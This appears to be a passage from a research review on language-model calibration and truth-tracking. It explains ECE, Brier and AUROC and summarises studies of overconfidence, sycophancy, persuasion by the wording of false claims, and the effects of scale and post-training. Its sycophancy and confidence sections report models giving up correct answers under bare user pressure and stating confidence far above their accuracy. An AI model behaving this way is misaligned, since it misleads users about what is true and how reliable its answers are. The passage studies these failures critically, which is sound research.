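Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort a model's answers into bands by confidence, such as 80–89%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The score is the average gap, and bands with more answers count for more:

ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

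The Brier score needs no bands. If c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both. The third score, AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

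AUROC = P(c right > c wrong) + ½ × P(c right = c wrong)

A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers 90% confidence and gets four of them right, and gives the other five 60% confidence and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two groups are 0.1 and 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The squared differences between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, for a Brier score of 0.225. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

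Suppose the model had instead given 60% confidence to all ten answers. It got six right, so its calibration error is zero. By this measure it has improved, although its confidence no longer helps a user pick out the wrong answers. The AUROC falls to 0.5, and the Brier score worsens slightly to 0.24.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated the same problem in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, using 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers to each. A constant guess of 50% had a calibration error of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another simulated method based its confidence only on how hard each question was, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence. It still had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A high AUROC can therefore come entirely from recognising hard questions.

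Stated confidence in real models behaves somewhat like this second method. Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from 11 models and compared the confidence given to different answers. Stated confidence differed between conflicting answers by only 3 percentage points more than between equivalent ones on science questions, and by 7 points more on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure people and things. Average confidence on PopQA was at least 61%, because the calibration error was 0.61 and the models were overconfident. If a model puts 90% on "Edinburgh" in one attempt and nearly 90% on "London" in the next, its confidence in the two answers adds up to almost 180%, and none of the three scores will reflect this.

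### Early evidence on scale and post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) is a major source of the claim that calibration improves with scale. It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model gave each option's letter as its confidence in that option. Larger models were better calibrated, as long as the prompt laid out the lettered options clearly. They were also better at judging whether an answer they had just proposed was true. These results fit the scoring-rule argument, since pre-training rewards probabilities that match frequencies.

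That argument covers only base models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gave early evidence that post-training can weaken the match between confidence and accuracy. On a subset of a multiple-choice exam, the base GPT-4 model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar distortion in their own post-trained models, but could largely undo it by making all the probabilities less extreme to the same degree. Post-training had therefore mostly changed the scale of their models' probabilities without removing the information in them.

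Both studies used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Most recent studies instead use the confidence that assistants state when asked, because companies often don't provide token probabilities. Pre-training doesn't directly train a model to write "90%" only when it is right 90% of the time, so good calibration on one measure doesn't guarantee good calibration on the other.

### Larger models score better

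Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, scored stated confidence by how useful it would be to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. This user accepts an answer if the model's confidence is at least some threshold t. The points follow the rule that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, with 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for a rejected one. Because users differ in how much risk they accept, Wu and colleagues averaged the result over all thresholds between 0 and 1. For a stated confidence s, this gives

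score = s for a right answer, and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one

A right answer given with 99% confidence earns 0.99 points. A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%. A model scores best on average when it states its true chance of being right.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on medical exam questions, competition mathematics and SimpleQA's obscure facts. Larger and more accurate models generally had better scores and lower calibration errors. On the medical questions, five of the six largest models scored between 0.70 and 0.76, while the three smallest scored between 0.39 and 0.48. Every model was severely overconfident on SimpleQA, with calibration errors from 0.49 to 0.84. The trend also had exceptions. GPT-4o solved 12% of the mathematics problems and Mistral's small model solved 5%, but GPT-4o scored far worse (−5.06 against −1.68) because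 it was much more confident in its wrong answers.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter tested spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic, and a quarter recall of a particular word in a well-known book. The last quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test and a small one, did worst, at 0.367.

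The larger model scored better than the smaller one in every generation of Claude and Gemini. OpenAI's models only partially fit this pattern. GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133) scored better than the full GPT-5 did with little reasoning (0.141, where lower is better), but worse than it did at its standard setting (0.117).

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences don't show that larger models are better at judging their own answers. A model that gave its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of a × (1 − a). Comparing each model's score with this baseline removes much of the effect of accuracy.

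| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant guess | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |
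| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 5% |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 36% |

*Accuracy and Brier scores from ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The last two columns follow from them.*

Anthropic's larger models keep their lead after this correction, and its newer models improve on its older ones, so something other than accuracy improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro loses its lead over the smaller Flash, and GPT-5 Nano matches the full GPT-5. The scoring may have helped Nano, which refused 18.7% of the questions, mostly over copyright. The researchers counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. The mix of questions also makes it easy to beat the constant guess. A model only has to be more confident on arithmetic than on questions it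 can't answer, such as the colour of a kiosk. The same ability gave Xia and colleagues' simulated method its high AUROC.

### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and published their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

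Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise from noise alone. If confidence reflects difficulty only loosely, it will change too little as questions get harder or easier. A test's difficulty can therefore determine whether a model looks overconfident, and the same test is easier for a larger model.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person reached. The model guesses the age at which the person died and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables give the true probability. For a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and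 the true probability was 92.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters (chat) | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (chat) | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 |

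*LifeEval results from Michael and colleagues. The best possible accuracy is 56.8%.*

The reasoning and chat models are about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain why the reasoning models' calibration error is a quarter as large. Size can't explain it either, because DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two have the same number of parameters. In the Llama pair, the larger model was more accurate but worse calibrated, because its confidence rose more than its accuracy.

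LifeEval is an unusual test, however, because the uncertainty is about when a stranger died, and a model can calculate the answer from rough knowledge of how long people live. Reasoning models may just be better at this calculation. Good results on LifeEval therefore don't show that a model can identify gaps in its knowledge, as SimpleQA requires.

### Confidence that stays still while accuracy rises

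Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested whether larger models adjust their confidence or only their accuracy. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options to correct a fault in their order.

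| Qwen2.5 size (parameters) | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if confidence were always 90% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.150 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.655 |

*Results on ARC-Challenge from Shen. The fourth column is the distance between 90% and each model's accuracy.*

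Calibration error fell by a factor of about twenty as the models grew, because accuracy rose toward a stated confidence that hardly changed. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. If the models had written "90%" after every answer, calibration error would have fallen slightly more, so the drop alone does not show that larger models have learned to judge their own reliability.

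The AUROC is the better evidence of self-knowledge, but it rose only from 0.52 to 0.66, and that gain was specific to the Qwen family. The largest Gemma model got 89% of the science questions right, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was almost no help in finding its errors. The three Llama models, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.53, 0.53 and 0.54.

The same pattern seems to hold for larger models on SimpleQA. Wu and colleagues tested three sizes of Mistral, which got 11%, 20% and 29% of the questions right and had calibration errors of 0.83, 0.69 and 0.64. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Average confidence would then be about 94%, 89% and 93%, roughly level even as accuracy rose with size. In their mathematics results, the same sum rises from about 68% for the small model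 to 87% for the large one, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose faster.

Calibration error can also fall without any change in a model. Shen fitted a simple curve to each model's answers on 200 practice questions and used it to adjust the model's stated confidence. For the smallest Qwen model on the science questions, this cut the calibration error from 0.497 to 0.022. The model's AUROC stayed at 0.522 because the curve doesn't change the order of the confidences. The adjusted confidences closely matched the model's low accuracy but still couldn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

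A single adjustment for extremeness, like the one Kadavath and colleagues made to token probabilities, can't always calibrate stated confidence. It divides the log-odds of each confidence by the same number, which brings 90% closer to 50% but never below it. If a model is always more than 50% confident but right only 22.4% of the time, as the smallest Qwen was on TruthfulQA, its calibration error must stay above 0.276, and Shen measured 0.283.

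Corrections like these also have little practical value when a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues recalibrated Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA and raised its score from −2.97 to 0.02, but a model with the same accuracy, about 19%, would also score 0.02 by stating 19% confidence for every answer. Shen looked for a confidence level above which a model would, with 95% certainty, be wrong at most 20% of the time, and found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test. The same stated confidence also corresponded to different error rates on different tests. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA, the error rate exceeded 20% for every model tested, in one case by about 30 points.

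### How training fixes the level of confidence

Post-training may explain why stated confidence stays so high. Michael and colleagues suggest that people prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings teaches confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different mechanism in on-policy distillation, a method in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The model writes an answer, and the copy, which has also seen something like the correct solution, assigns probabilities to each token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model learns the copy's confidence without having seen the solution that justifies it.

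Zhang and colleagues tested how distillation affects confidence in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, using science questions and tasks that required software tools. Distillation raised average confidence in every comparison, in one case to 99.6%. But accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight comparisons. Their figures therefore don't support their conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on science questions, for example, one form of distillation raised accuracy from 31% to 49% and confidence from 90% to 97%. The harm was clearest in the same model's results on the tool tasks. Among pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the share in which the right answer had strictly higher confidence fell from 40% to 9%.

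To address this, they had the model attempt each training question several times, then trained it to state the share of successful attempts as its confidence. Eight attempts per question were enough, and the training did not reduce accuracy. On the tool tasks, the model's average confidence fell to 70%, close to its accuracy of 71%, and the share of correctly ordered pairs rose to 56%.

They then repeated the comparison on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After ordinary distillation, the models' average stated confidence was close to 100% at every size. After the modified version, which trained them to report confidence accurately, it rose with accuracy as the models grew. Calibration carried over only partly to new subjects. A model that learned to state its confidence on tool tasks had a calibration error of 0.36 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.60 after ordinary distillation.

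How researchers ask for confidence can also have a large effect. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, while accuracy and the ranking of answers hardly changed.

### Frontier models

Shen's models are much smaller than today's leading systems, some of which do vary their confidence. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 stated confidence levels across the whole range from 0 to 100%, and its answers were right more often at each higher level. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every question.

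Other frontier models behave more like Shen's. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to read values from images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% of the answers right, with average stated confidence of 97.9% and 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 97.8%, but it got only 84.3% right. GPT-5.6 Sol would beat Fable 5 on calibration error in this quiz, although a model that always stated 98% confidence would do just as well. The quiz has only 34 underlying questions, each in three versions, so small differences mean little. Small models can be more extreme. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an on-device language model stated 98.8% confidence on average and had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

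In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a frontier model's confidence on much harder problems. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then attempted them over about three weeks. The researchers removed eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty statements, leaving 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, and it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

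| Stated probability | Problems | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

*Results from Khaitan and colleagues.*

The calibration error was 0.513, about the same as the smallest Qwen model's on school science questions. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by giving a probability of 50% every time. But the AUROC was 0.71, higher than any that Shen measured, so a mathematician could have used the probabilities to decide which problems to try first. With only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be as low as 0.5 or as high as 0.9.

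Part of the overconfidence comes from how the problems were selected. The model chose the ones it rated most promising, so it tended to pick problems it had overestimated. The list also left out every problem to which the model gave less than a 50% chance, where its judgement may have been better. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

Evidence on when models released in autumn 2026 decline to answer comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer deducts one, and a refusal leaves the score unchanged. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

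Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Its net score implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, or roughly 70% of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered wrongly on 11% of the questions it did not get right. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, so it gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but was better at withholding wrong ones.

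This difference could come from caution as well as self-knowledge. Under this scoring, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Fable 5.1 was right about three quarters of the time when it committed to an answer, so much of its guessing may have raised its score. Model size does not predict refusals either. In *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier edition from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, at 1%, with only about a billion parameters. A model can reach a figure this low by refusing nearly every question, just as a constant guess can reach a calibration error of zero.

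## Whether beliefs follow evidence rather than assertion

A model can be accurate and well calibrated simply because its training text repeated the right answers often enough. To test whether its beliefs track the truth, in Nozick's sense, researchers need two experiments. In one, they change the evidence in the prompt and check whether the answer changes. In the other, they change something with little bearing on the truth, such as how forcefully a user states a claim, and check whether the answer stays the same.

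### Why one test is not enough

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, ran both tests on four open models. When a model answered a question correctly, a simulated user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, the user supplied a reference note, such as the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. The yielding rate is the share of right answers that a model dropped after the unsupported challenge. The updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrected after reading the note.

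A model that never changes its answer has a yielding rate and an updating rate of 0%, while a model that accepts whatever it last read scores 100% on both. The yielding test alone would give the first model a perfect score, and the updating test alone would give the second one a perfect score, although neither model's answers depend on the quality of the evidence.

| Model (parameters) | Yielding | Updating | Updating when the user says "I think" before the same note |
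|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

*Averages over four sets of questions, from Ma and colleagues.*

The two Llama models performed similarly despite their different sizes. Qwen3 resisted pressure best but also updated least. Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1's yielding rate fell by 33 percentage points, but its updating rate fell by 54. Training the models to both resist pressure and update reduced this trade-off but did not remove it.

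Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found models close to both extremes in *Wavering Oracles*. The researchers suggested a wrong option after a model answered correctly, and the right option after it answered incorrectly. Selectivity is the share of wrong answers that a model corrected minus the share of right answers that it gave up.

| Model | Accuracy at first | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity (points) |
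|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 65.1% | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |

GPT-4o-mini appears to resist pressure here only because the user named an option. Nee and colleagues also tested vague doubt and claims that an authority disagreed. GPT-4o-mini answered correctly at the start and after all three kinds of pressure in only 30% of trials.

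The small open models in this study could reply with only one letter, which may have exaggerated their behaviour. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) challenged models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 never changed its answer when it had to reply at once. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens first, it gave up 20% of its right answers and corrected 34% of its wrong ones.

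An assertion from a reliable person is also evidence, and how much it should change a model's answer probabilities depends on the model's prior confidence. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of three wrong options at random. A small model assigns 70% probability to the right option and 10% to each wrong one. If the expert endorses a wrong option, Bayes' theorem raises the small model's probability for that option to 75%, so it should switch. A larger model that starts with 97% on the right option and 1% on each wrong one should still assign 77% to the right option and keep its answer. Both models weigh testimony in the same way, so larger models could become harder to mislead just because they start with more probability on the right answers.

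### TruthfulQA

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, which many people think causes arthritis. Models either wrote a short answer or chose from several options. The best model's written answers were truthful for 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

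The scoring-rule argument implies that base models will learn common mistakes, and *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a follow-up post from the same team, explains the TruthfulQA result the same way. By then the trend had largely reversed, and the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often scored highest.

The reversal also appears within model families. In Shen's tests, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 22% to 79% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 14 billion parameters), from 25% to 51% in Llama (1 to 8 billion), and from 24% to 67% in Gemma 3 (1 to 12 billion). Guessing would score about 26%. But Shen's models were all post-trained assistants, while most of the 2021 models were not, so size alone can't explain why the trend changed direction.

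Shen obtained these scores after fixing a flaw in the test. In the single-answer multiple-choice version that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, such a program scored 24.8%.

The fault matters for any study that used this form and asked models to reply with a letter, because small models often favour one position. Suppose a small model picks the first option on half the questions, regardless of content, and gets 40% of the rest right. It would score 70% on the faulty version and about 32% on the repaired one. A larger model that uses the content of every question and gets 70% right would score 70% on both, so the two models would look equally accurate on the faulty version. The usual scoring method, as *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes it, instead picks the option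 whose full text the model assigns the highest probability. The order of the options does not affect that method unless the prompt lists them.

Shuffling doesn't remove every shortcut. On TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version, a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions, slightly more than the largest Qwen2.5 model scored with them. Its creators now recommend a version with two options per question, partly because models could look for the odd one out among several options.

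Even a fair score is a weak indication of whether a model tracks the truth. The test questions come with no added evidence, and corrections to popular misconceptions are widely published, so a model can do well by having memorised them.

### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how the wording of a false claim affects whether a model accepts it. They replaced the answers in 3,462 facts with wrong ones and expressed each false claim in 19 ways that vary four features, making 65,778 statements.

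| Feature | Kinds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 7, including direct statements, suppositions, commands and questions | "Remember that London is the capital of France." |
| Source | 3: an authority, someone's belief, hearsay | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." |
| Certainty | 2: strong and weak | "The capital of France might be London." |
| Tone | 7, including formal, sarcastic, poetic and child-directed | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." |

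After each statement, they asked whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. A model followed the context if it answered "no" and then "yes", and followed its memory if it answered "yes" and then "no". They counted only facts that the model had answered correctly without the statement. The context-following rate is

rate = answers following the context / (answers following the context + answers following memory)

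If a model follows the context on 300 facts, follows its memory on 500 and gives contradictory answers on 200, the rate is 300/800, or 37.5%.

Across 16 models, commands, appeals to authority, formal language, suppositions, emotional appeals and child-directed speech were unusually persuasive. Weak claims, questions, reports of someone's belief and counterfactuals were unusually unpersuasive. Some of this is sensible, since an authority's word is better evidence than an ordinary person's, but phrasing a claim for children gives no reason to believe it. The result for suppositions is harder to interpret, because a model that reads "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then says London is the capital may just be following the premise.

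The context-following rate generally fell with size in Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion). The smallest Gemma assistant accepted almost every false claim. Among Qwen3 assistants, the rate stayed high from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, except on wordings that varied the source. The largest Qwen3 model is an unusual case because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. Post-training usually lowered the rate, but it raised the rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 18.1 points, so the effect of post-training also depends on the model family.

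All the claims in this test are false, so a model that ignored its prompt would get the best possible score. Du and colleagues also required models to know each fact, but not with any particular credence. The fall in Llama and Gemma may therefore come from firmer memories, as in the example of the expert.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested how the position of a misleading note affects a model's answers, although position carries no information about which answer is correct. Ni inserted a note arguing for a wrong option into questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise almost always answered correctly. The model got 67% of them wrong when the note came before the question, and 40% when the same note came after the options. When the note contained no argument, it caused more errors after the options than before the question. Attributing the note to an authority instead of another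 participant, or replacing a hedge with a flat assertion, raised the error rate by 10 to 27 points, though a source's authority and confidence can reasonably affect a belief.

### Sycophancy, size and post-training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Perez and colleagues found in early work that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, found that larger models within the same family were less sycophantic. They told models to defend a position in a debate while a user disagreed for up to five rounds. The Qwen2.5 assistant held its position for an average of 0.83 rounds at 7 billion parameters, 3.65 at 14 billion and 4.90 at 72 billion.

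This result may reflect obedience more than belief, because the models were instructed to defend the position. *FIGS* (2026) also points out that the user never gave a reason to change, so a model that nothing could persuade would get a perfect score. Size mattered much less when Hong and colleagues asked questions that contained a false assumption and the user kept insisting on it. The same three models then held out for 1.93, 2.31 and 2.35 rounds. Ignorance explains only some of these failures, because when asked directly, the models recognised that most of the assumptions they had let pass were false.

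Hong and colleagues also compared base models with assistants after one round of disagreement in the debates. When the first reply had supported the assigned position, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model kept to it 71% of the time and the assistant 15%. At 72 billion parameters, the base model kept to it 89% of the time and the assistant 100%. Post-training therefore weakened the small model's resistance and slightly strengthened the large one's, so comparing only the assistants would make the whole difference look like an effect of size.

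In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through each stage of training. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, comes before preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many researchers had blamed preference training for sycophancy.

| Model (parameters) | Test | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
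|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion) | Facts | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Facts | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | Facts | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| SmolLM3 (3 billion) | Opinions | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | Opinions | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

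*Sycophancy scores from Yang and colleagues. "Facts" measures how often a model abandoned a right answer to a mathematical or medical question, and "Opinions" how often it sided with the user's stated views.*

Instruction tuning made all three models more likely to echo opinions but less likely to abandon correct facts. Preference training had smaller effects, in both directions. The factual scores are the relevant ones for truth-tracking, and they don't follow model size, since the smallest model finished with the lowest score. The first column is the least reliable because Yang and colleagues had to discard many incoherent replies from the base models.

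In Lee's results for Qwen3, the apparent effect of model size depends on the length of the reply. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gave up 3.9%, 8.4% and 13.0% of their right answers after a challenge, which makes the larger models look more sycophantic. But they also corrected more of their wrong answers (3.3%, 12.3% and 21.8%). With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the two larger models behaved almost identically, giving up about 13% of right answers and correcting 43% of wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model began with 66% accuracy, so the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2% − 0.66 × 13.6%). The user had given no evidence, so the gain came from the model reasoning further about the question.

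Other comparisons disagree about the effect of size. *SyPS* (2026) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least sensitive to social cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found no clear relation with size among 13 small models playing characters. Among small models that judge images, *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found much less sycophancy in larger ones, but *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that total sycophancy mostly rose with size while deference to authority fell. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted models by release date and found no significant trend since 2024, even though capabilities rose greatly.

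### Firmer memories or better judgement

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four frontier models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The models accepted the same claim more often when it was attributed to a source with a better stated record. When the user and a more reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer made little difference. The models' answers therefore respond to the strength of the evidence, and a wish to please the user can't fully explain their deference.

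Opus 5, the larger of Anthropic's two models, accepted 21% of the user's claims and 27% of a reliable source's. Sonnet 5 accepted 78% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would favour Opus by a wide margin, but half the claims were correct answers to questions that the model had first got wrong. Opus therefore accepted at most 54% of the reliable source's corrections, while Sonnet gave up at least 96% of its right answers when the reliable source contradicted them. Firmer knowledge might justify Opus's resistance where its first answer was right, but not where it was wrong.

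Nee and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are better evidence that something beyond accuracy can improve. The models' initial accuracy differed by only 4 points, but their selectivity differed by 44, almost entirely because GPT-4o accepted far more corrections. The suggestions the models received were bare assertions, though, so GPT-4o may simply have been better at recognising a right answer when given one. The two models may also differ in post-training.

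He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, separated the effects of evidence and pressure by giving models a passage that supported one answer, a user who insisted on another, or both. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly, and subtracted how often it followed the user from how often it followed the passage. Between the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, this difference rose from 21 to 26 points when everything came in one message, but fell from 25 to 9 when the passage and the pressure came after the model had already answered. The passages were deliberately false, so a model that rejected one because it knew the right answer was counted as resisting evidence.

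None of these comparisons gives large and small models the same initial confidence in the claims being tested, so they can't show whether larger models judge evidence better or hold more facts firmly. Separating these explanations would require testing models on invented facts they could not have memorised, and varying the source's reliability separately from the tone and position of the claim. If larger models then responded more to reliability and less to tone and position, scale would have improved their ability to track the truth as well as their memory.

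## Models trained on small artificial worlds

Researchers often can't tell whether a chatbot's contradictions are its own or copied from its training text. They can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on sequences from an artificial world, such as a board game or a street grid, because they control the training data. They also know the true state of the world at every step, so they can check whether the model's activations encode it.

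### Othello

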